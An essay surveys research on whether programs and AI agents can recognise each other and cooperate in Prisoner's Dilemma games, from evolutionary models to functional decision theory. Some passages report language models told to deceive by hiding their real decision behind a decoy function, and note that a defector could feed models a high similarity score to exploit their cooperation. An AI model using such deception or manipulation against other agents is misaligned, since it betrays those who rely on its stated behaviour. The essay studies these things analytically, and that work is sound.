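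### Would an accurate enough test spread?

Under the condition above, nobody gains by abandoning the test once everyone uses it, but a population might still never start using it. In the imitation model of Levine and Pesendorfer, a strategy prevails in the long run if it beats every rival even when the rival makes up half the population.

Suppose half of a large population uses the recogniser and the other half always defects. The recognisers average 1 + (1 − r) − a/2, because they sometimes cooperate with defectors by mistake. The defectors average 1 + 3a/2. The recognisers do better only if

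2a + r < 1.

With equal error rates, the test now has to be right more than two-thirds of the time. A test that is right 65% of the time would support cooperation in a population that already cooperated, but in the long run imitation would lead to defection.

This agrees with a general theorem by Levine and Pesendorfer for games in which each move lowers the player's payoff by a fixed amount and raises the opponent's by a fixed amount. They assume that all strategies are equally easy to identify. Players using the surviving strategy act as if, before any evidence, there were an even chance that the opponent uses it too. In the long run nearly everyone uses it, so almost every "stranger" result is a mistake, but the players still punish each other. At an error rate of 10%, they get 2.8 each instead of 3.

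Errors can also leave players worse off than if they had no test. Levine and Pesendorfer consider a trading game in which players can cooperate, refuse to trade, or harm the other at a loss to themselves. At some intermediate levels of accuracy, the surviving strategy refuses to trade with opponents who seem to be its own kind and harms those who seem different. Without any information, everyone would have refused to trade. In the 2007 version of their paper, Levine and Pesendorfer conclude that outcomes improve as the information becomes more accurate, and that they are fully efficient only when recognition is perfect.

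The assumption that all strategies are equally easy to identify matters a great deal. In another example, players can identify their own kind perfectly until a strategy enters that nobody can distinguish from any other. Cooperation then disappears in the long run, even though the test still works on every other pair of strategies.

### A small chance of detection over many rounds

Block and Levine study players who each choose a *code of conduct*, which specifies how everybody should play. Before the game, each player receives a private signal indicating whether the other is using the same code, and the signal may be wrong. Block (2014), in *Essays on Self-Referential Games*, describes how a computer program could play this way, with one part that analyses the opponent's program to produce the signal and another that turns the signal into a move.

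For a single Prisoner's Dilemma, their condition has the same form as the one derived above. Repetition makes much weaker signals sufficient. Normally, rational players who know when a match will end defect throughout. Defecting is safe in the last round, so neither player has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Block and Levine consider a code with two instructions:

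- If the signal is "same code", cooperate until the opponent defects, and then defect for the rest of the match.
- If the signal is "different code", defect in every round.

The assumption here is that two players with the same code always recognise each other. The best way to cheat is to follow the code until the last round and then defect. The cheat gains one point if the signal fails to expose it. If the signal does expose it, the opponent defects from the start, and the cheat loses nearly all the benefit of cooperating.

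With Nakayama's payoffs and a match of T rounds, where T is at least 2, an honest player gets 3T. If q is the probability of detection, a cheat expects

(1 − q)(3T + 1) + q(T − 1),

so cheating doesn't pay when q is at least 1/(2T + 2). In a single game, the signal has to expose a defector one time in three. In two rounds, one time in six is enough. In ten rounds the figure is about 4.5%, and in a hundred it is about 0.5%. With Block and Levine's own payoffs, which make cooperation more valuable, the requirement is 1/(4T + 2).

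Block and Levine's main theorem extends this to repeated games in which players see only unreliable private evidence of each other's moves. Economists already knew of strategies for such games that let a patient player gain only slightly by deviating. The theorem shows that any chance of detecting a deviation from the code, however small, can remove that gain, because a detected player loses more than the deviation was worth.

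Detection can also make people report honestly when they have nothing left to gain. In an example from the 2012 version, Block and Levine imagine people who live for three periods. They can give a gift in the first, receive one in the second, and report how someone else behaved in the third, at a small cost to themselves. A code covers a whole life, so someone who plans not to report may be found out in the second period and refused a gift. Reporting is worthwhile if its cost is less than the value of the gift multiplied by the increase in the risk of refusal. If the gift is worth 3 and a report costs 0.1, reporting is worthwhile once non-reporters are refused about 3.3 percentage points more often than others.

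Even to reach these small probabilities, the signal has to draw on something other than the opponent's moves, such as the program's text, because a cheat who defects only in the last round makes exactly the same moves as an honest player until then. Repetition also makes false rejections more harmful, because one mistake leads to defection for the rest of the match. If each player wrongly rejects the other 10% of the time, the average payoff is about 2.6 per round in a ten-round match, compared with 2.8 in ten separate single games.

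### Cooperation based on a single number

The test discussed so far has only two possible results. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) instead give each player's program a number that measures how different the two programs are. This is the only information the program has about its opponent. The simplest programs in their model cooperate if the number is at or below some threshold.

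One of their examples uses the same payoffs as Nakayama. The number each program sees is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If both players choose a threshold of 1, there is no gap, so the number never exceeds 1 and both always cooperate.

Suppose the row player lowers its threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so each program receives a number between 0.1 and 1.1. The row player's program cooperates 80% of the time and the column player's 90%. The row player gains 0.2 by cooperating less often but loses 0.3 because the column player also cooperates less often, so it gets 2.9 instead of 3. At a threshold of 0.5, the row player never cooperates and gets 2.5. Neither player can gain by changing its threshold alone, so the original pair is in equilibrium.

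Small differences disrupt cooperation much less here than they do between self-recognisers, since thresholds of 1 and 0.9 still produce cooperation most of the time. But the players still have to agree on a threshold, because any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium. If both choose 0.5, they cooperate half the time and get 2 each. If one player then moves to 0.6 alone, the programs become less similar and that player gets only 1.7.

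Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. Any outcome that gives each player at least their threat point is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. This holds even if the measure can take only the values 0 and 1. In the proof, the measure is 0 when both players submit the agreed programs, so it does little more than the text comparison in Tennenholtz's proof.

More natural measures rule out many of these outcomes. Suppose the measure treats the two players alike and is lowest for exact copies, and a player can always look as different as possible from its opponent without restricting its own moves. In a symmetric game whose payoffs add up in the way Nakayama's do, every equilibrium then gives both players the same payoff, unless another equilibrium is at least as good for both and better for one. This is because a player getting less could submit a copy of the other's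 program and do better. These conditions exclude the bargain in which one player gets 1.5 and the other 3.5.

To test whether programs could learn to cooperate in this way, the researchers trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperating meant reproducing one mathematical function and defecting meant reproducing another. Each player received −1 for full mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. The measure of difference was the average distance between the networks' outputs on random inputs, with some noise added. In each run, the researchers trained the two networks alternately, each to respond better to the other.

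All 26 runs that started from random settings went badly, with an average payoff of −5.26. If the opponent's cooperation doesn't yet depend on similarity, defecting is the best reply, so neither network has a reason to start cooperating. In 28 other runs, the researchers first trained each network separately to do well against copies of itself and against random networks. Of these runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage, then less once they trained against each other.

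The result shows that cooperation based on similarity can survive some training in which each player pursues its own payoff. It doesn't show how players would obtain a trustworthy measure of how much they differ, because the experimenters supplied it. The experimenters could estimate the difference by sampling because their networks always produce an output. For arbitrary programs, no program can compute a measure that is zero exactly when two programs behave alike, because that would decide whether any two programs behave alike, which is undecidable.

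### Opening moves and secret handshakes

Players who can't read each other's programs can still try to recognise each other by how they play. Graaskamp's entry in Axelrod's tournament did this by playing tit for tat for 50 moves, defecting on move 51 and then playing tit for tat for five more. An opponent playing tit for tat would reply by defecting on move 52, but a copy of the program would defect on move 51 too.

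In a 200-move match, each twin loses only 12 of a possible 600 points to the check. Both defect on move 51 and then copy each other's defections through move 56, so for six rounds each gets 1 point for mutual defection instead of 3 for mutual cooperation. But the check covers only the first 56 moves, and any program that made the same moves would pass, whatever it did afterwards.

A team from the University of Southampton used recognition differently in a 2004 revival of the tournament. It entered 60 of the 223 programs, which identified one another by a coded sequence of five to ten opening moves. When two of them recognised each other, one cooperated for the rest of the match while the other defected. They defected against all other programs, which held down their rivals' scores. Southampton took the first three places, and many of its other entries finished near the bottom.

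The Southampton team's success is good evidence that a few moves can identify a partner, but its programs didn't use recognition to cooperate mutually. With the tournament's usual payoffs, a pair earns 5 points per round when one program cooperates and the other defects, and 6 when both cooperate. The team gave up points overall to concentrate them in a few winners. It also faced no rivals who knew its code, and a program that did could have played the opening moves and received the cooperation meant for the team's winners.

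Economists call such a code a secret handshake, after a 1990 paper by Arthur Robson. Wiseman and Yilankaya's *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* studies a version in which players can give up some of their payoff to send a signal before each round. A population that always defects is vulnerable to newcomers who send the signal, cooperate with anyone else who sends it, and defect against the rest.

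Suppose sending the signal lowers a player's payoff by 0.1. With Nakayama's payoffs, a newcomer gets 0.9 against a defector and 2.9 against another newcomer, while a defector always gets 1. The newcomers do better once they make up more than 5% of the population. But a mimic that sends the signal and then defects gets 3.9 against a newcomer, so mimics spread. When they have driven out the cooperators, every mimic gets 0.9, and a player who doesn't send the signal gets 1. The signal then dies out, leaving a population of defectors that cooperators can again invade by using a signal to recognize each other.

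A handshake has a false-acceptance rate of 100% against defectors that have learned it. Like a green-beard label, a defector can copy it without adopting the behaviour it is supposed to indicate. It works only while it is secret, or while a defector would lose more by sending it than it would gain.

### What have experiments with language models measured?

Language models can read programs that no simple text comparison could match. The best one that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested scored well above the 60% accuracy derived earlier. But the strategies it read came from a public library and weren't written to fool a reader. An opponent trying to fool the model might find programs that it nearly always gets wrong.

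Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also asked a model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. In each of ten runs, the model wrote two programs independently, and these played each other for 20 rounds. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After rounds in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 moves.

This suggests that two programs can cooperate without an agreed text, but it shows little about recognition. Both programs came from the same model with the same instructions, and no defector took part, so the experiment couldn't measure false acceptance. The instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat when the analysis of the code was inconclusive. Two programs that did only that would have cooperated in every round without reading each other's code. The instructions also suggested counting the words for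 cooperating and defecting in the opponent's code, a method that is easy to exploit.

In a separate experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner let another model, Kimi K2, rewrite its programs over ten rounds after seeing its opponent's previous code. Some players were told to deceive where it helped. One plan was to hide the real decision behind a decoy function that looked like a simple rule. The players told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards, as the players came to rely on what had happened in earlier rounds.

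Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, also have models write programs in reply to an opponent's code. They name Rice's theorem as an obstacle to verifying arbitrary programs, and use language models as "approximate interpreters" instead. A model repeatedly revises one player's program, guided by the program's score and by tests of whether the code runs. The method solved several coordination games and a task in which players gather food together. Players in these games want compatible outcomes, so the results don't show how well a model would detect an opponent that benefits from being misread.

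Other researchers tell models who or what their opponent is. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models play a 20-round game. In each round, players receive 10 points and choose how many to put into a shared pool, which the experimenters multiply by 1.6 and divide equally. With two players, each point contributed returns 0.8 points to each player, so contributing raises the pair's total but lowers the contributor's own.

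Some models were told only that they were playing "another AI agent". Others were told they were playing themselves, which was false in the first two studies because GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3. In the first study, each combination of instructions ran for 100 games. When both players had instructions to favour the common good, all four models contributed less on average if told they were playing themselves, by between 0.4 and 2.8 points per round. They contributed more, by between 2.0 and 3.3 points, when both players had selfish instructions.

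The second study reworded the instructions and stopped reminding the models who their opponent was. Most of the differences shrank to less than a point, and with selfish instructions two of the four changed direction. In a third study, four real copies of each model played together. Sonnet 4, when instructed to favour the common good, contributed up to about 2.5 points more if told it was playing copies of itself, the reverse of the first study. All three studies measured how models react to a label, and none required a model to recognise its opponent. In the first two, a model that had correctly recognised its opponent would have rejected the label.

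Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, replaced the label with a similarity score. They told nine models how similar each was to its opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma, from 0% to 100%, and sampled ten decisions at each level. Six of the models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in seven of ten decisions, but never cooperated at 100%.

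The researchers then told five of the models where the score supposedly came from. Whether it came from a test of moral judgement or of expert knowledge made little difference. Some models cooperated even when the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B largely discounted such scores, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random score was 100%.

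The choice of test mattered much more when Kundu and colleagues calculated real scores from the models' answers. Scores from questions about moral choices were high, and the models obtained about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation. On a hard test of expert knowledge, the models' answers differed so much that, given the resulting scores, they defected almost every time. When the models instead judged each other's similarity from answers and explanations on the same test, they gave much higher scores and cooperated far more. A high enough score from any source could therefore be enough for a defector to get such models to cooperate, without imitating their code or their opening moves.

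## Can an agent know that another shares its decision procedure?

Most of the language models in the similarity-score experiments cooperated once the score was high enough. Their choices fit Rapoport's argument from the first section that players who reason alike will choose alike and so should cooperate. That argument applies only if the two players are alike and each of them knows it.

### Rapoport's argument

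Howard notes that Rapoport did not press the argument and later supported a different solution. Douglas Hofstadter revived it in *Scientific American* in 1983 and called people who reason this way *superrational*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it has four steps:

1. My opponent reasons as I do and faces the same problem.
2. So whatever I conclude, my opponent will conclude too.
3. So either we both cooperate or we both defect.
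4. I prefer the first, so I should cooperate.

The dominance argument for defecting works against any opponent, rational or not, but Rapoport's argument works only for a player who recognises that the opponent is similar. Howard calls this recognition crucial. Most players in a tournament that Hofstadter ran defected, so they seem to have preferred the dominance argument.

Philosophers usually stipulate that an agent knows the other shares its decision procedure. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe an agent who plays against a perfect psychological twin in a separate room. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way.

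Without that last sentence, the twins may do no better than strangers. Suppose two agents are exact copies but neither suspects it. Each follows the dominance argument and defects, and with Nakayama's payoffs each gets 1. Their moves match, as Rapoport predicted, but both would have done better by cooperating. If only one of them learns that they are copies, they no longer have the same information, so step 2 fails. The informed copy can work out that the other will defect, and does best by defecting too. An agent that wrongly believes it has met its copy may cooperate with a defector and get 0.

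The agent doesn't have to be certain. Let t be the probability that the opponent is a copy with the same information. Suppose that any other opponent cooperates with probability s, whatever the agent does. The agent then expects

- 3t + 3s(1 − t) from cooperating, and
- 1 + 3s(1 − t) from defecting.

Cooperating is better when t is more than 1/3, whatever s is. Kin selection gave the same threshold for relatedness, for the same reason. In the twin dilemma above, cooperating costs $1,000 and gives the other player $1,000,000, so cooperating is better when the chance of facing a twin is more than one in a thousand. This calculation treats the agent's own choice as evidence about the opponent's, which many decision theorists reject.

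### What has to be the same?

"The same decision procedure" can mean at least four things, and a program can check some of them more easily than others.

| What the two agents share | Can a program decide it? |
|---|---|
| The same text | Yes |
| The same function, that is, the same output on every input | No, and it can't always confirm it either |
| The same subroutine for this game | It can compare two subroutines, but can't always tell whether a subroutine determines the move |
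| The same output in this match | It can confirm this by running both if both answer, but can't always rule it out |

Rapoport's argument requires only the last of these, but the outputs have to match whichever move the agent chooses. An agent that is about to defect against a program that always defects will make the same move as its opponent, but only by coincidence. If it concluded that the opponent would also match cooperation, it would cooperate and get 0.

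An agent can't run both programs to check whether they share a decision procedure, because one of them is the agent itself and the simulations would never end. An agent that already knew its own output would have nothing left to decide.

Sharing a text or a function avoids this difficulty because it guarantees equal outputs without revealing them, but only when the inputs are equal. The programs E and F from the first section compute the same function but make different moves because each reads the other's text, so their inputs differ.

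An agent can sometimes prove that it and its copy will make the same move even though their inputs differ. Suppose one copy is the row player and the other is the column player, and their program stores the name of the role but never uses it. Replacing "row" with "column" throughout a complete record of the row player's run gives a correct record of the column player's run, which ends in the same move. The agent can prove this before it knows what the move will be.

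### Does Rice's theorem stop agents from reading each other's code?

The LessWrong post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much from studying AI source code* uses the theorem to argue that no agent A can reliably read the source code of an arbitrary agent B and find that B has some property. Discussions of decision theory often assume that A can do this. By this argument, an agent could not tell which decision theory another agent uses, even if the two were clones, or even which one it uses itself. The post suggests that this might protect agents from blackmail by others that had read their code.

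The claim about clones confuses the question of which decision theory an agent's code implements with the question of whether its clone has the same code. An agent may be unable to answer the first question and still answer the second by comparing the two texts. Rapoport's argument requires only that the agent know that it and its clone share a procedure, not what the procedure is.

Rice's theorem is also poorly suited to questions about decision theories, because it concerns what programs compute, not how. A program that weighs expected payoffs and then cooperates may behave the same as one that just outputs C. Fox (2024) concludes, against earlier work by Alfonseca and colleagues, that the theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait, such as being moral or intelligent. Such traits may still be undecidable. No program can always tell whether another will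 ever reach the part of its code that weighs payoffs, just as none can always tell whether another will call an agreed subroutine.

Blackmailers also don't need to know a target's decision theory, only whether the target would pay, which depends on a single output. Whether a target would pay is also undecidable over all possible targets, but a blackmailer can choose a target it can predict.

Most of the replies to the post point out, as Rice did, that particular programs can still be analyzed. For example, a program consisting of "return 0" clearly halts. One commenter adds that the post's reasoning proves too much, since it would mean that nobody could show anything about any program. This objection is correct, and it refutes the claim in the post's title. How much it helps an agent depends on where its opponents come from. If their programmers had no interest in having them misread, most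 will be ordinary programs that a good reader can understand. But a programmer who looks for the exceptions can still fool an agent that is right about typical programs.

An agent is safe from deceivers if it answers "don't know" and defects whenever it has no proof, like the cautious player described earlier. But it also defects against honest opponents whose code is hard to analyse. Two such agents might have the same decision procedure, written in different ways, and still both answer "don't know" and get 1 each because neither can prove that the procedures are the same.

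Honest agents can reduce this work by making their code easy to read. One commenter mentions Idris and Coq, languages in which every program that passes an automatic check will halt. The check shows that proof by machine is practical, but a program that always defects passes it too. A standard form helps to show that two agents are alike only if it covers everything that affects the move, which the shared subroutine considered earlier does not. The supplied proofs described earlier meet this requirement because they are about what the program does. Like every method that relies on code, they assume that the code on display is the code that runs.

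Two agents could avoid that assumption by using a builder they both trust. Each sends the builder a text, and the builder makes one machine for each different text. Each agent may then hand control of its move to the machine made from its own text. Suppose both send the instruction "if both players have handed over control to this machine, cooperate for both; otherwise defect". Both then hand over control and get 3, whereas an agent that kept control would get at most 1. The agents now share a procedure, but they had to agree on its text, and neither has learned anything about how the other originally made decisions.

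Agents that can't see each other's code have to rely on past behaviour, which is weaker evidence. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* points out that many combinations of preferences and decision procedures produce the same behaviour. Suppose an opponent has cooperated in every match. It may be superrational, or it may care about the other player's payoff as much as its own, in which case cooperating is best for it whatever the other does. A selfish player who can't tell which kind it faces doesn't know whether defecting would bring 1 or 4.

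### Does correlation make recognition unnecessary?

If two agents are alike, their choices will agree whether or not anyone has verified the likeness, so perhaps the correlation is enough and verification is unnecessary. *Evidential decision theory* takes this approach, recommending the act that would be the best news. Cooperating is good news if the opponent is sufficiently more likely to cooperate when the agent does, and the agent can judge this from statistics without reading any code.

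Suppose that, in past matches, opponents cooperated 70% of the time with agents that cooperated and 30% of the time with agents that defected. Cooperating then earns an average of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, and defecting earns 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9. An agent that assumes these figures apply to its own match will cooperate without having recognised its opponent.

The agent has still had to learn something about its opponents. Two copies with no such evidence will both defect, as the uninformed copies did above. Correlation ensures that they make the same move, but their beliefs about the correlation determine which move they make. An agent also can't establish the correlation just by accepting Rapoport's argument. Two people may both find the argument convincing in general but disagree about whether it applies to their current opponent, and then the one who cooperates gets 0.

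Howard describes two quite different programs that can cooperate only if one can identify the other. A "superior" program runs on a computer fast enough to work out what a slower program will do against it, and then makes the same move. Because their moves always match, the slow program should cooperate. It has too little time to simulate the fast program, but it can store a copy of that program's text and check whether its opponent's text is identical. Without that check, the slow program would defect against an unknown opponent, the fast program would predict this and defect too, and both would get 1.

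Correlations can also mislead an agent about what its choice affects. In the *smoking lesion* problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares use against evidential decision theory, smokers are more likely to get cancer, but only because a lesion causes both the cancer and a love of smoking. Not smoking would be evidence against having the lesion, but it wouldn't remove it. Howard cites A. J. Ayer's older example of a Calvinist who abstains from sin in order to have been saved. Similarly, if an agent and its opponent tend to cooperate only because they attended the same school, the agent can't change the school's effect on its opponent by choosing differently now.

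### Functional decision theory

*Causal decision theory* avoids such mistakes by counting only what an act causes. An agent's choice has no effect on what its twin decides in another room, so a causal decision theorist defects, and so does the twin. Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent to take account of the correlation between the twins but ignore the one produced by the lesion. In *functional decision theory* (FDT), an agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results wherever that function is computed.

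Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference with calculators. If two working calculators add 6,288 and 1,048, both display 7,336, even if they have different designs and nobody has connected them. Yudkowsky and Soares say both results *subjunctively depend* on the same function. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is only a coincidence, and painting one green would leave the other pink. The twins' choices are like the two sums, whereas cancer does not depend on the function that decides whether to smoke.

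An FDT agent chooses the action a that maximises

E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)].

Here V is the payoff, P holds the agent's beliefs, x is what it has observed, and G is a graph of what depends on what. The operator "do" sets the output of the agent's own decision function to a, then updates everything that depends on it in G. The function refers to itself, which Yudkowsky and Soares justify with Kleene's recursion theorem. In the twin dilemma, setting the output to "cooperate" makes both twins cooperate, for $1,000,000 each. Setting it to "defect" gives $1,000 each, so the agent cooperates. Levinstein and Soares (2020) say more generally, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, that everything that computes the function changes together in the scenarios such an agent imagines.

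An FDT agent needs the graph before it can decide. If G has no arrow from the agent's function to the twin's move, the agent treats that move as fixed and defects. Two FDT agents that share a function but whose graphs lack the arrow therefore get $1,000 each. If the graph wrongly has an arrow from the agent's function to the move of a stranger who always defects, the agent cooperates and gets nothing. FDT specifies how an agent should use the knowledge that another shares its function, but leaves open how to get that knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares describe working out such dependencies from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

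Another difficulty is that an agent has to imagine its function giving an output that it doesn't give, which is like imagining that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, notes that both papers on FDT acknowledge that they lack a satisfactory account of such suppositions. This is a small problem for exact copies, because any value we suppose for one must hold for the other, but a much larger one for near-copies. A 2026 essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, asks whether there is any fact about how other functions would differ in the impossible world where the agent's own function gave a different output. If there isn't, an agent facing a near-copy has no correct graph to find.

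### Is there a fact about which function a system computes?

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that there is no fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. Suppose a foreign calculator works just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly where ours shows none. If the sign means "negative" there, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates it, so the two run different algorithms. If it means "positive", they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. The physical facts are the same either way, so MacAskill concludes that whether the algorithms match depends on how we choose to interpret the symbols.

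This would be a deeper problem than undecidability. Two programs either compute the same function or they don't, even when no program can find out which. If MacAskill is right, there may be no fact about whether two brains, or a brain and a computer, compute the same function.

Robin Hanson had raised a similar worry in the LessWrong discussion *what program are you*. If an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the program it implements, it needs to know which program that is. It should choose as though it controlled every physical object if the program is the laws of physics, but only itself if every physical state counts as a different program. Yudkowsky replied that an agent can describe itself in several valid ways at once. When a calculator shows 6 after someone enters 3 + 3, we can describe this as a fact about addition, about even numbers or about the calculator's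 circuits. Sound reasoning from these descriptions will never lead to contradictory conclusions about another calculator.

The reply deals well with the foreign calculator. If ours shows 7336, the other will show −7336, and we can work this out without deciding whether the algorithms are "the same". Likewise, an agent needs to know only how its opponent's move would vary with its own. The contrarian from the earlier section is like the foreign calculator, since it runs the agent's program and reverses the result. The rules of the game fix what C and D mean, so an agent that knows it faces a contrarian should defect and get 4 while the contrarian cooperates, even though one could describe the contrarian as computing the same function in a different notation.

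In a program game, the rules settle most of what MacAskill finds indeterminate, because they specify the inputs and outputs. The remaining problem is how to infer one program's output from another's, and Yudkowsky's reply assumes a sound method for doing so. Wei Dai made this point in the same discussion, using a Prisoner's Dilemma between two players with different programs. A player who knew how to infer the opponent's decision from their own would not need to ask which program they were. Yudkowsky agreed that such inference is a large unsolved problem, but considered it a general problem about reasoning that an outside observer of the match would also face.

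MacAskill's other objection concerns *Newcomb's problem*, in which a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expected the agent to leave behind an open box containing $1,000. The predictor might rely only on the fact that Scots tend to leave the open box and the English tend to take it. It would not be running anything like the agent's algorithm, so FDT would treat the connection as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. We can change this predictor step by step into one that fully simulates the agent. MacAskill argues that at some point a tiny change must reverse FDT's advice, which seems implausible.

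The same could happen with an opponent that differs from the agent a little more each time. A sudden change is less strange there, because the agent has to cooperate or defect, and any threshold rule switches at some point. FDT's defenders would still have to explain where the dependence ends. They can't do this with a graded measure of similarity, since two unrelated programs may agree on every case tested.

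### When copies need to choose differently

Copies are at an advantage in the Prisoner's Dilemma because they want to make the same move. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* compares two games in which each player chooses heads or tails. In the correlation game, both players get 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't. In the anti-correlation game, both get 1 if they choose different sides and 0 otherwise.

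Two exact copies that know they are copies can win the first game, because if one picks heads for any reason, the other will too. The second game requires different choices, so they lose if they choose without randomness. If they can toss independent coins and each chooses heads with probability p, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. Knowing that they are alike helps them in this game only by giving them a reason to toss the coins. If their random numbers are also identical, they always make the same choice and get 0.

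Yet swapping the names "heads" and "tails" for one player turns each game into the other. Game theorists normally assume that renaming the options makes no difference, so the post concludes that superrational reasoning irreparably violates a basic condition of rationality.

This is less paradoxical once we include the players in the description. Suppose both copies output "heads", and we swap the labels for the column player only. The column player's output now stands for the other side of the coin. To keep the actual choices the same, we would have to edit the column player's program, and then it would no longer be a copy. Whether two players count as copies thus depends on the labels, as with the foreign calculator. The post is right, though, that a theory built on likeness can't give the same advice in both games.

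The copies can do better if they differ in some way they can use. If each can see its number, player 1 can choose heads and player 2 tails. But numbered twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma could also choose differently, so Rapoport's second step would no longer be guaranteed. A commenter familiar with distributed computing suggests that each copy toss a coin ten times and send the other the results as a ten-digit binary number. The copy with the smaller number then chooses heads and the other chooses tails. The numbers match only once in 1,024 attempts on average. This requires independent coins, because perfect copies in identical surroundings would get the same tosses and send each other the same number.

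Yudkowsky and Soares mention a similar game, in which the organisers punish anyone who makes the same move as a copy of a certain FDT agent. That agent always loses, while agents that use other theories may win. They consider the game unfair and would prefer to give each agent a version that uses a copy of that agent, but they know of no general way to convert one version into another. Skalse (2021) gives a method for constructing a problem case against any decision theory. One possible response depends on when two decision problems count as equivalent, and Skalse notes that accepting it would also change how we compare theories in familiar cases such as Newcomb's problem.

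In a program game, a difference in the programs' text can replace player numbers as a way for the players to choose different actions. Let S be a program with index s that chooses heads if its opponent's index is greater than s, and tails otherwise. Two exact copies of S both choose tails and get 0 in the anti-correlation game. Adding a space to the end of one copy gives it a larger index without changing how it responds to any given opponent. The original then reads the larger index and chooses heads, while the padded copy reads s and chooses tails, so both players get 1.
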